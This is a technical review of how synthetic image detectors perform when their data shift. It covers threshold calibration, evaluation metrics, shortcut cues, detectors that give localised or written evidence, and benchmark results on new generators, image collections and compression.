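# Robustness of synthetic image detectors under distribution shift, with and without localised evidence

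## What a synthetic image detector reports and how image data shift

A synthetic image detector is a program that estimates whether a generative model made a picture. Interest in these detectors has grown as generated pictures have become more realistic. In 2023, a fabricated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread through verified accounts on X and briefly pushed the stock market down. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, opens with this episode. Many detectors are label-only, meaning they return just "real" or "generated", or a score. Evidence-giving detectors also mark the regions that look generated, explain them in words, or both. It is an open question whether the extra output makes a detector more reliable on unfamiliar images, and whether it helps a person check the verdict.

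Most generated pictures come from three families of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one producing images and the other classifying images as real or generated. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. All three can leave traces of the generation process, called artefacts. These can be visible flaws, such as a malformed hand or garbled text, or statistical traces, such as the regular pixel patterns that appear when a network enlarges a small internal grid to full size (upsampling).

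### From image to score to label

Developers build a label-only detector by giving a neural network many pictures labelled real or generated and adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. For each new picture, the network computes one number, the logit, which can be any positive or negative value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The detector then compares the score with a threshold, 0.5 by default, to assign a label.

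The default is right only while the data stay as they were in training. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, work out how far the best cut-off moves when they do not. Training makes the logit an estimate of the log-odds that a picture is generated. If the real photographs stay the same and only the generated ones change, the logit needs this correction:

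Δ(x) = log [ p_new(x | generated) / p_train(x | generated) ] + log [ odds_new / odds_train ]

Here p(x | generated) is how likely a picture like x is among generated pictures, and the odds are the ratio of generated to real pictures in the data. The second term can be large by itself. Suppose half the training pictures were generated, but only 1% of the pictures on a platform are. The odds fall from 1 to 1/99, the term equals −4.6, and to make the fewest errors, the detector should label a picture generated only if its score is above 0.99. The first term usually has the opposite effect. Pictures from a new generator resemble the generated training pictures less, so their scores drop and the detector labels too many of them real at a threshold of 0.5.

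Yang and colleagues assume that the first term is roughly constant for a new source, so a single number can correct the threshold. They estimated that number from 100 images of the target data, without changing the networks. The accuracy of RINE, a 2024 detector trained on Stable Diffusion pictures, rose from 53% to 97% on pictures from the generator GLIDE, and from 81.8% to 97.9% on average over eight generators. CNNSpot, an older detector, stayed near 50% on pictures from BigGAN. RINE's scores already separated real pictures from generated ones and only the threshold was wrong, whereas CNNSpot's scores overlapped too much for any threshold to help. The correction also needs a sample of the new data, which someone facing an unknown generator may not have.

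Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before an out-of-distribution test, which uses images from generators, sources or processing absent from the training data. For example, *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes trying 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on validation images and fixing the one with the best balanced accuracy before testing on the shifted images.

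### Measuring the verdict

Recall is the share of generated pictures that a detector labels generated. The false-alarm rate is the share of real pictures that it labels generated. Precision is the share of its "generated" labels that are correct, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. For example, a detector that labels every picture real is 90% accurate on a set of 900 real and 100 generated pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones, so the same detector scores 50%.

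These measures all depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that real pictures tend to score higher than generated ones. Average precision also covers all thresholds, but summarises precision. A high AUC with poor accuracy points to a misplaced threshold. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) find this pattern in several published results.

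Precision also depends on how common generated pictures are. Jia and colleagues take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate and apply it where 1% of the pictures are generated. Out of 10,000 pictures, it flags 90 of the 100 generated pictures and 99 of the 9,900 real ones, so fewer than half of the pictures it flags are generated.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a detector's training images and the images it has to classify. The term covers largely unrelated changes.

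A new generator produces different artefacts. Xu and colleagues report that a standard classifier trained on GAN images often misses diffusion images, and that retraining it on diffusion images does not make it generalise across GANs or even to other diffusion models. They attribute this to the network memorising the fingerprints of the generators in its training set. Detectors are more likely to transfer between generators that share components, and upsampling is the shared component most often suggested.

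New subject matter, or a new source of real photographs, can make a detector fail even when the generator is familiar. If every real training picture shows a car and every generated one shows a face, a network can score perfectly by telling cars from faces. A shortcut like this separates the classes in one dataset but has no lasting link to image generation. The real photographs used for training are also often old. In *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) reviewed 15 detection datasets and found that eight took real pictures from ImageNet (2009) and seven from LSUN (2015). Over 90% of photographs now come from smartphones, which merge several exposures and clean up the result with neural networks related to image generators.

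Whether a detector errs in flagging such a photograph depends on what "real" means. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever the phone then did to it, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. They ran twelve detectors on phone photographs, setting each threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the rate of missed generated pictures. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of 9,115 photographs when its threshold was set on older GAN images, and 39.1% of the same photographs when it was set on a 2026 mix of generators. No detector exceeded an AUC of 0.624 on the 2026 mix, so a threshold that balanced the two errors there was bound to produce many of both. The result is weak evidence about the newest phones, since only 212 of the 935,399 photographs in the pool came from phones released in 2021 or later.

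Later processing, such as compression, resizing, blurring, taking screenshots or photographing a screen, can erase faint artefacts. It can also create shortcuts. If the generated training images are PNGs and the real ones are JPEGs, a network may learn to tell them apart by their compression traces. Developers can prepare for this shift more easily than for a new generator, because they can compress and resize their own training images.

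Local editing replaces part of a real photograph. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An editor can paste the new region into the original, which leaves every other pixel unchanged, or let the model regenerate the entire image, although only one region changes in meaning. Methods that locate forgeries can handle pasted regions but struggle with regenerated images. Detectors that score the whole image can flag regenerated images but cannot locate the edit. This is because many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, and decoding it re-renders the whole photograph and leaves traces outside the edited region (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*).

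A detector keeps working under a shift when the cue it relies on remains, and each of these changes can damage different cues. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained only on real and fully synthetic images. The best one, whose training included repeated compression, had an AUC of 0.96 on photographs regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.93 after heavy JPEG compression. Yet all the detectors performed near chance on edits covering less than 5% of the image, presumably because they depended on traces spread over the whole frame. In Jia and colleagues' review, the detector SAFE was 88.4% accurate on unseen generators but only 58.6% accurate on unseen subject domains under the same protocol. A claim that a detector "generalises" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the shift.

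### Forms of output

When a detector reports only a label, a person has only the picture to examine. Grad-CAM, a common method, can add a heatmap afterwards. It measures how strongly each of the network's internal feature maps affects the score for "generated", then uses these measurements as weights to sum the maps into a coarse overlay. This needs no extra training, but the overlay does not identify what is in the areas it highlights, and the detector's training did not tie its response to flaws that people can see.

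Other detectors learn to output localised evidence, such as a box or a pixel mask, from examples with marked flaws. When people supply or check those marks, or the descriptions that go with them, the training counts as human-aligned supervision. This supervision takes a lot of work. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 52,000 images and selected only a subset for marking. They employed 12 annotators, put each selected image through three rounds of marking, and ended up with 3,035 annotated images.

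The usual measure of a predicted region is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 50 pixels, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33, although each box covers half of the other. For a small flaw, the IoU can be low even when the predicted box fully encloses it. A 10,000-pixel box around a 1,000-pixel flaw has an IoU of only 0.1. A high IoU shows that the predicted region agrees with an annotator's region, but not that the region influenced the verdict.

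The detector in *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a 32-by-32 map of evidence values between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight the image features before classification, so the map influences the verdict. Each patch's weight is one plus its evidence value, which means a patch with no evidence still counts half as much as one with the maximum.

Written explanations generally come from a multimodal language model. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A multimodal one also converts an image into numerical vectors and processes them together with the text, so its predictions depend on both. Developers adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here pictures paired with verdicts and explanations. Xu and colleagues note that another language model produces the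 first version of most of these explanations. They also say that the approach can produce descriptions of physical law violations that convince a reviewer, but that it tends to produce empty statements about vague textures or colour shifts and may describe flaws that do not exist.

Some systems combine several forms of output. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that zooms into suspicious regions and then returns a verdict, a general statement about the image, and a list of boxes with a written claim for each. The list may be empty when the detector finds no clear local flaw.

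### Plausible, verifiable and faithful evidence

Evidence is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it influenced the detector's verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which drew this distinction for language software, warns that either property can occur without the other. Verifiable evidence is specific enough for a person to check against the image.

A detector's score can depend on something other than the flaw a person would notice. In an invented example, a detector gives a score of 0.94 to a generated picture of a woman at a fruit stall. The lettering on the stall's sign is garbled, and the sky contains a faint repeating pixel pattern that no person would notice. Smoothing away the pattern cuts the score to 0.30, but covering the sign, or anything else, hardly changes the score.

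| Possible explanation | Plausible | Verifiable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lighting feels artificial." | Yes | No | No |
| A box on the awning: "It has seven stripes." | No | Yes | No |
| A heatmap over the empty sky | No | No | Yes |
| A box on the sign: "The letters form no words." | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim about the sign is true and useful for judging this one picture, but it gives a false account of the detector, which might fail to flag the next picture with a garbled sign if no sky were in view. A box on the woman's hand labelled "six fingers", when she has five, would be hallucinated evidence. A reader could check the label and see that it is wrong, but it may persuade one who does not look.

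Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider it largely irrelevant to a person deciding a single case. Their example is a program that reports whether a maze has a way through. Given only the answer, a user must trust it or solve the maze, but a highlighted path takes seconds to check, however the program found it. Zhang and colleagues worry more about unfaithful explanations, because a wrong verdict with a convincing but unsupported explanation is harder to catch than one with no explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Fok and Weld confine their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help to predict whether a system will generalise, which is the concern under distribution shift.

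The maze comparison is also too favourable to image detection, because a valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but a confirmed oddity in a picture does not necessarily prove that a model generated it. Deng and colleagues therefore asked three annotators to judge whether the text of each boxed claim matches what is in the box, and whether the flaw is more specific to generated images than something like smooth skin, which retouched photographs also show. A failed claim does not show that the picture is real, just as one blocked path does not show that a maze has no exit.

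People can settle both of those points by looking. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the detector, such as removing the cited region and seeing whether the score falls. These experiments are proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness.

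## Theoretical arguments for and against training on evidence

### Why labels leave the choice of cue open

A label gives a network the right answer for a training picture, but not the reason for it. If several cues separate real pictures from generated ones, a detector can learn any of them, and its accuracy on further pictures from the same source will not show which it learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on such held-out data, and show that these predictors can behave very differently after deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation data although, judging by Grad-CAM heatmaps, they relied on different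 visual cues.

If the training data cannot distinguish between two cues, more data of the same kind will not show which one will remain reliable on other data. That requires knowledge from outside the dataset. In *EviDet*, Zhang and colleagues apply this point to image detectors, writing that labels constrain the output but "not the basis of the decision", so a detector can use position, subject matter or file format. People who know what generators get wrong could supply the missing knowledge by marking those errors in images.

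If detectors trained on the same labels from different random starting weights all stayed accurate on unfamiliar images, training on localised evidence would not be needed to make them robust.

### An invented example

Suppose half of the training pictures are generated, and 99% of the generated ones are PNG files while 99% of the real ones are JPEGs. File format then matches the label for 99% of the pictures. Garbled lettering, a visible flaw, appears in 70% of the generated pictures and seems to appear in 5% of the real ones. A detector that relies only on this flaw correctly classifies 70% of the generated pictures and 95% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of (70 + 95)/2 = 82.5%.

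If someone re-encodes every file as a JPEG, the file format no longer carries any information, but the lettering is still garbled. The usefulness of garbled lettering for detection then depends on how often a new generator produces it.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy, format cue | Balanced accuracy, flaw cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 99% | 82.5% |
| Re-encoded, same generator | 50% | 82.5% |
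| Re-encoded, new generator with the flaw in 40% of images | 50% | 67.5% |
| Re-encoded, new generator with the flaw in 10% of images | 50% | 52.5% |

Here the labels favour the format, because it is the better cue on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a mismatch between training and deployment as a separate problem from underspecification, where the labels leave the choice of cue open, though marked evidence could in principle help with both. The example is plausible, since Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found a format shortcut in their own training data.

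A detector could also combine the cues. If they are independent within each class, the ideal logit is the sum of their log-odds. A PNG adds 4.6 and a JPEG subtracts 4.6, while garbled lettering adds 2.6 and its absence subtracts 1.2. The lettering terms are too small to change the sign set by the format, so on the training data this detector makes the same decisions as one that ignores lettering. After re-encoding as JPEGs, a picture with garbled lettering scores −2.0 and one without scores −5.7, so the detector labels both real. Its accuracy is 50%, but a threshold between those two scores would raise it to 82.5%. A collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that label training missed the useful cue, and marks are the right remedy only if label training did miss it.

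### How marks narrow the choice

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training objective. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for general image classifiers. The network minimises the usual classification loss plus λ times a measure of how far its evidence departs from the regions people marked. The method finds that evidence by searching for regions that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. If the most influential region lies outside the marks, training reduces its influence. Training also penalises any further support the prediction draws from other unmarked regions.

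Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out what such a restriction can gain. Let h be the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that fit the marks to within a tolerance τ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error(h) ≤ error(h*) + 2R + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

Here h* is the best classifier that meets a slightly stricter tolerance, and n is the number of labelled examples. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the permitted classifiers could fit random labels. Marks shrink the set of permitted classifiers, which lowers R. But if the tolerance is too tight, the set may contain no good classifier, which would raise error(h*).

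For a linear classifier on evenly spread data in 100 dimensions, requiring the weights to point within 30 degrees of a reference direction halves the bound on R. Because the bound is proportional to 1/√n, the constrained classifier needs only a quarter of the labelled examples to reach the same bound as an unconstrained one. The saving is just as large when the reference direction is wrong, but the best permitted classifier is then worse.

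This theorem assumes that the test and training data come from the same distribution. It shows that marks can substitute for labels, but not that they help under distribution shift. They help there only if the cues people mark remain more reliable than the cues the marks exclude. In the invented example, the flaw remains more reliable than the format by a wide margin at a rate of 40%, but only barely at 10%.

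Marking a region may also fail to stop a detector from relying on the shortcut. Compression traces run through the whole picture, including the pixels inside a box around garbled lettering, so a detector can use only the marked region and still respond to the file format. A written description such as "the letters form no words" is more specific, but it excludes the shortcut only if the detector's verdict depends on the description.

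In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem in chest X-rays. They arranged their training set so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view, then reversed the pattern for the test. A network trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance. Training the network to respond the same way when the pixels outside the expert's box were scrambled raised the AUC to 0.68, but its heatmaps overlapped the boxes slightly less than before. Penalising sensitivity outside the boxes gave the best overlap but an AUC of only 0.49. When view and disease were unrelated, the scrambling method lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

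Training with boxes helped under the shift, but apparently not by moving the network's attention into the boxes. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". They used small datasets and large, deliberately constructed shifts, so the result may not apply to image detectors. *CAMAL* (2026), which uses object outlines to guide where a network attends, supports a similar conclusion. Its main benefit was better-placed attention, while gains in task performance were "more modest and context-dependent".

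The case for marks would fail if detectors trained with them did no better on unfamiliar images than detectors trained on the same images with labels alone. It would also fail if boxes drawn at random helped as much, because the benefit would then come from the extra training task and not from what people know about flaws.

### Traces without a location

A generator produces every pixel of a fully generated picture, so the evidence can be anywhere in it, whereas a box implies that the evidence is in one place. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, copied one random patch of each picture across the frame, so that detectors could use only that patch. Accuracy was still 90% on a test set built around Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer*, divided face pictures into 16 equal squares and trained classifiers on a single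 square from each. Accuracy was 98.78% with a random square, compared with 99.01% for the whole picture. Kuturin and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as "a statistic spread over the frame rather than a compact object".

If that is right, penalising a detector for responding outside the box trains it to ignore genuine evidence. It may also make the detector fragile. Yang and colleagues report that masking a single patch reduced the accuracy of existing detectors by 18.7% on average, which they attribute to networks relying on the first easy patches they find. Detectors that drew on more of the picture generalised better. Their own training method works in the opposite way to boxes. It passes randomly chosen patches of real photographs through a diffusion model, so that the trace can appear anywhere.

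Designers who want a map of evidence for fully synthetic images have to invent a training target for it. *EviDet*'s training data include masks for edited photographs but none for fully synthetic images. For those, Zhang and colleagues favour patches whose fine detail changes most when they shrink the image and enlarge it again, a target based on a hypothesis about upsampling rather than on human annotation.

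The two patch experiments show that traces are widespread, but not that these traces survive a change of generator, which the objection also requires. Regions are also not equally useful, since the most visually complex squares in *Look Closer* gave 94.91%. The paper's authors could not fully recover how they had selected their models. The objection is also weak for edits pasted into a real photograph, because those edits have a specific location.

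To test whether the evidence that matters under shift is localised, one could hide the marked regions in pictures from a new generator and, separately, hide equal areas elsewhere. If a detector that generalises well lost its accuracy only when the marked regions were hidden, that evidence would be localised. Another test is to vary the weight that a detector gives to flaw-free regions.

### Useful traces that people cannot see

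People can mark only what they notice. Suppose the pictures in the invented example also carry an unnoticed upsampling trace that gives 90% balanced accuracy, even on the new generator. A detector confined to garbled lettering would reach 67.5% at most. Here the tolerance in the bound is too tight and excludes every good classifier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat human marks as weak guidance that may not cover every legitimate feature.

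How much a detector loses depends on how strictly its training enforces the marks. *EviDet* uses every patch and changes only the weights. *FakeXplain* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2026) rewards a multimodal language model separately for a correct verdict, for boxes that overlap the annotators' boxes, and for valid formatting. The model writes its boxes before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on them, but no reward requires it to. Training this loose can leave both invisible traces and shortcuts in use. A strict penalty is more likely to exclude the file format, but also more likely to exclude the upsampling trace.

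Invisible traces are useful to a detector only if they survive in the file. Heavy compression can erase a faint pixel pattern but leave a garbled sign visibly garbled, so the objection that training on visible flaws discards these traces is stronger for clean files from a new generator than for pictures that have passed through several platforms. The most informative test would compare a detector trained on visible flaws with a label-only detector on clean generated pictures in which annotators can find nothing wrong. If the first matched the second, its training could not have discarded much.

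### Images with no describable flaw

Ji and colleagues concede that their work does not cover fully realistic synthetic images "without semantically describable flaws". In their view, all current explainable detectors are limited by their dependence on flaws that people can perceive. Their annotators had already encountered this problem. Some of the selected high-quality images had no single conclusive region, and blurred contours or depth of field were more likely to show that the image was synthetic.

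The total variation distance between real and generated images, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates the known bound that a detector's recall cannot exceed its false-alarm rate plus this distance. With a distance of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of generated images. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detector beats always guessing the more common class when the distance is zero. If the distributions differ at all, some detector can reach a balanced accuracy above 50%. But when one class is much more common, a small difference may not be enough for any detector to beat that guess on plain accuracy.

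The best possible balanced accuracy, whether from the full image or a single cue, is one half plus half the distance. For garbled lettering in the invented example, the distance falls from 0.65 (0.70 − 0.05) to 0.35 or 0.05 with the new generators, so the best balanced accuracy falls from 82.5% to 67.5% or 52.5%. A list of visible flaws summarises the image, and summarising can never increase the distance. The distance measured from visible flaws may therefore fall to zero while the distance between the full images does not. A detector trained only on labels would then still have differences to find, even though an annotator would have nothing to mark.

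*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* argues that the full gap between real and generated images will never close, but this relies on the hypothesis that they always differ by some minimum amount. Aczel and colleagues found that the gap was still wide for small diffusion models trained on 19 datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. A fine-tuned network distinguished real from generated images almost perfectly on most of the datasets. Neither the hypothesis nor the experiment implies that people can see the difference. The objection would no longer be convincing if annotators could find a specific flaw in nearly every picture from each new generator, without finding similar flaws in real photographs.

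### Why finding no flaw does not show that an image is real

Finding a flaw is more informative than finding none. In the invented example, with equal numbers of real and generated pictures, garbled lettering raises the probability from 50% to 93% that a picture is generated, while its absence lowers the probability only to 24%. For a generator that garbles lettering in 10% of its pictures, finding no garbled lettering lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%, because most of that generator's pictures lack the flaw, as real ones do.

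A flaw doesn't prove that a picture is generated either, especially where generated pictures are rare. If they make up 1% of the total, garbled lettering raises the probability that a picture is generated to just 12%, even with the original generator. But an annotator can point to the lettering and argue about it, which isn't possible with the absence of every possible flaw.

This asymmetry shapes how developers train evidence-giving detectors. Ji and colleagues left real images unannotated because they "lack synthesis flaws", and they prompt the model to answer that a picture with no obvious errors "may be real". Zhang and colleagues suppress the *EviDet* map on real images because it represents signs of forgery, not of authenticity. Kuturin and colleagues call an empty map on a real photograph "an honest answer", but it gives a reader nothing to check. An evidence-giving detector therefore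 offers little more than a label-only one for pictures that it labels real.

The imbalance between evidence for "fake" and evidence for "real" depends on how often generators leave recognisable flaws. If they did so in 99% of their pictures, finding no flaw would be strong evidence that a picture is real, cutting the probability that it was generated from 50% to about 1%. If flaws are much less common, support for a "real" verdict has to come from something that only a camera leaves, such as its sensor's noise pattern, which Nebioglu and colleagues expect a diffusion model's decoder to weaken.

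## Benchmark tests of label-only detectors on unfamiliar images

Label-only detectors often exceed 95% accuracy on new images from the generators they were trained on. On other images, results range from a drop in accuracy of four percentage points to complete failure, where the detector gives real photographs higher fake scores than generated ones. Performance depends largely on whether the benchmark changes the generator, the real photographs, the processing, or several of these.

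### A new generator with familiar real pictures

Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, trained 17 image classifiers to tell real photographs from generated pictures. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. The generated pictures came from three models released in late 2025 (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) and were shrunk to the same size. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers replaced the generated pictures with 10,000 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using the same prompt system and shrinking method. Accuracy across the classifiers fell from 97.3–99.9% to 79.2–96.1%. The smallest loss was 3.8 points and the largest was 18.2 points, for ConvNeXtV2-Base. That network's recall on generated pictures dropped from 94.7% to 58.4%, but it still labelled 99.99% of the real photographs correctly.

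*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* describes a similar test on artworks in ten styles, using five detectors trained on 105,000 images made by people, Latent Diffusion or Stable Diffusion 2.1. The test set paired 10,000 unseen human artworks with 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated from descriptions of those artworks. Balanced accuracy fell from 92.6–99.7% to 66.9–78.3%. The detectors missed 43–58% of the generated images but wrongly flagged only 0.2–8.2% of the human artworks.

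Most errors in both studies were generated pictures labelled as real, a result the test designs made likely. *GenSyn10* evidently used the same real pictures in both tests, because each of the 17 classifiers labelled an identical share of real pictures correctly both times, so the false-alarm rate could not change. The other study took its human artworks from the same collection as the training ones. These tests show that recall falls with a new generator, but not whether false alarms stay rare when the real pictures are also unfamiliar.

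The two studies differ in how much ranking ability the detectors lost. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, every *GenSyn10* classifier had an AUC of at least 0.98. ConvNeXtV2-Base had the lowest accuracy of the 17 but the highest AUC, 0.9988, so a lower threshold would have recovered nearly all the pictures it missed. Its opposite rankings on the two measures are hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' conclusion that a network's architecture is the main factor in how well it withstands a new generator. The high AUCs may also be partly due to resizing. All the generated pictures were shrunk with one method that was not used on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a classifier could use that difference to tell them apart.

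For the art detectors, AUC fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.97. At any threshold, balanced accuracy is at most (1 + AUC)/2. This limits the weakest detector, ResNet-18, to 90%, below the 92.6% it reached on familiar generators, so it ranked images less well and no change of threshold could have fully restored its accuracy. The best detector achieved 78% against a limit of 98%, and a better threshold might have recovered much of that gap.

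### "Real" as the default label

A common explanation for these misses is that detectors learn the fingerprints of the generators they were trained on and treat any picture without one as real. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, trace the idea to work by Ojha, Li and Lee in 2023. These fingerprints are easy to detect, so a network trained on labels may learn little about real photographs.

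The explanation can account for both a misplaced threshold and a loss of ranking. Suppose a detector's logit is 8s − 4, where s is the strength of the familiar fingerprint, which is 0 in real photographs and 1 in pictures from the training generators. Photographs then score 0.02 and the training generators' pictures score 0.98. If a new generator leaves a similar but weaker trace, with s = 0.3, its pictures score 0.17. The detector labels them real at a threshold of 0.5, although they still rank above every photograph. If another generator leaves no such trace, its pictures score 0.02, and no threshold can separate them from photographs.

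On this account, detectors should score unfamiliar generated images between real photographs and familiar generated images, and should still rarely mistake real photographs for generated ones. Benchmarks that also change the real photographs are a harder test of both predictions.

### Moving between image collections

Willi and colleagues built their main detector on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. They left CLIP's weights unchanged, used it to convert each picture into 1,024 numbers, and trained a single linear layer to turn those numbers into a logit. For comparison, they trained a conventional convolutional network, which picks up fine pixel patterns.

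The researchers used three collections. CNNSpot, the dataset for the older detector of the same name, has training pictures from one GAN and test pictures from 11 generators, most of them GANs. SynthBuster+ pairs somewhat dated photographs, mainly of streets and outdoor scenes, with diffusion pictures of similar content. SynthCLIC, which the researchers created for this study, contains photographs by professionals and phone users. Imagen 3, two FLUX models and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium each generated a counterpart to every photograph from a description of it.

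The measure is mean average precision, which is the average precision for each generator against the matching real pictures, averaged over generators. Random scores would give about 0.5 on these three collections. The last column of the table shows results on the evaluation set of Community Forensics, a separate project that trained a detector on about 5.4 million images.

| Detector | Training data | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot | Community Forensics |
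|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with linear layer | SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| CLIP with linear layer | SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CLIP with linear layer | CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| CLIP with linear layer | All three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional network | SynthCLIC | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Convolutional network | CNNSpot | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
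| Convolutional network | All three | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Community Forensics | 5.4 million images | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The CLIP detector does well when tested on the collection it was trained on, with an average precision of 0.96 on CNNSpot and 0.92 on SynthCLIC. When trained on SynthCLIC and tested on CNNSpot, it scores 0.42. That is worse than it looks, because even an exactly reversed ranking scores 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, when there are equal numbers of real and generated pictures. Willi and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.094 for this transfer, so the ranking was almost completely reversed.

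Under the default-label explanation, pictures without a familiar fingerprint should score about the same as photographs, for an AUC near 0.5. These pictures scored well below photographs, and adjusting the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. The detector tends to give higher scores to clean, polished pictures, and many of the GAN pictures in CNNSpot are small and visibly flawed, so it may have treated roughness as a sign of a real camera.

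A CLIP detector trained on SynthBuster+ scored 1.00 on that dataset but 0.61 on SynthCLIC, even though SynthBuster+ contains pictures from all four SynthCLIC generators. Different photographs, subjects and prompts were enough to remove most of its advantage over chance.

Training on a broad range of images helps detectors handle unfamiliar ones. The Community Forensics detector was trained on 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators and as many real images. It scored 0.99 on its own evaluation set and 0.97 on CNNSpot, but 0.87 on SynthCLIC. On the Community Forensics evaluation set, two detectors with narrower training each did poorly on a different family of generators. The CLIP detector trained on SynthCLIC averaged 0.87 on latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image, but 0.36 on GANs. A convolutional network trained on CNNSpot averaged 0.39 on latent diffusion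 models and 0.80 on GANs. The GAN averages cover only two generators. The Community Forensics detector scored at least 0.93 on every family.

It is less clear which part of the broad training improved the results. Community Forensics differs from the other detectors in its network, number of training images, generators and real photographs. The CLIP detector trained on all three collections used only about 19,000 images and matched Community Forensics' score of 0.87 on SynthCLIC, but it had the advantage of training on SynthCLIC images.

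### Compression, noise and resizing

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, introduced the AIGIBench benchmark to test detectors under more realistic conditions. They trained 11 detectors on 144,000 pictures, with ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generators, and tested them on 25 sets that include face swaps and pictures from social media. They then repeated the test after processing every picture in one of three ways: JPEG compression at quality 50, faint random noise, or halving the image's size and enlarging it again.

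The table gives averages over the 25 sets for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Processing | Real pictures labelled real | Generated pictures labelled generated | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | None | 96.8% | 63.0% | 82.6% |
| SAFE | JPEG | 100.0% | 0.0% | 48.7% |
| UnivFD | None | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| UnivFD | JPEG | 91.1% | 33.0% | 71.6% |
| NPR | None | 93.8% | 41.9% | 73.9% |
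| NPR | JPEG | 100.0% | 0.2% | 59.2% |
| NPR | Halved and enlarged | 94.8% | 34.3% | 81.0% |

Compression made most of the 11 detectors label almost everything real, but recall alone does not show whether a detector can still rank generated pictures above real ones. SAFE lost both its recall and its ability to rank the pictures. UnivFD missed far more generated pictures than before, but its average precision dropped by only four points, which suggests that the threshold was the main problem. When the pictures were halved in size and then enlarged, NPR's recall fell although its ranking improved.

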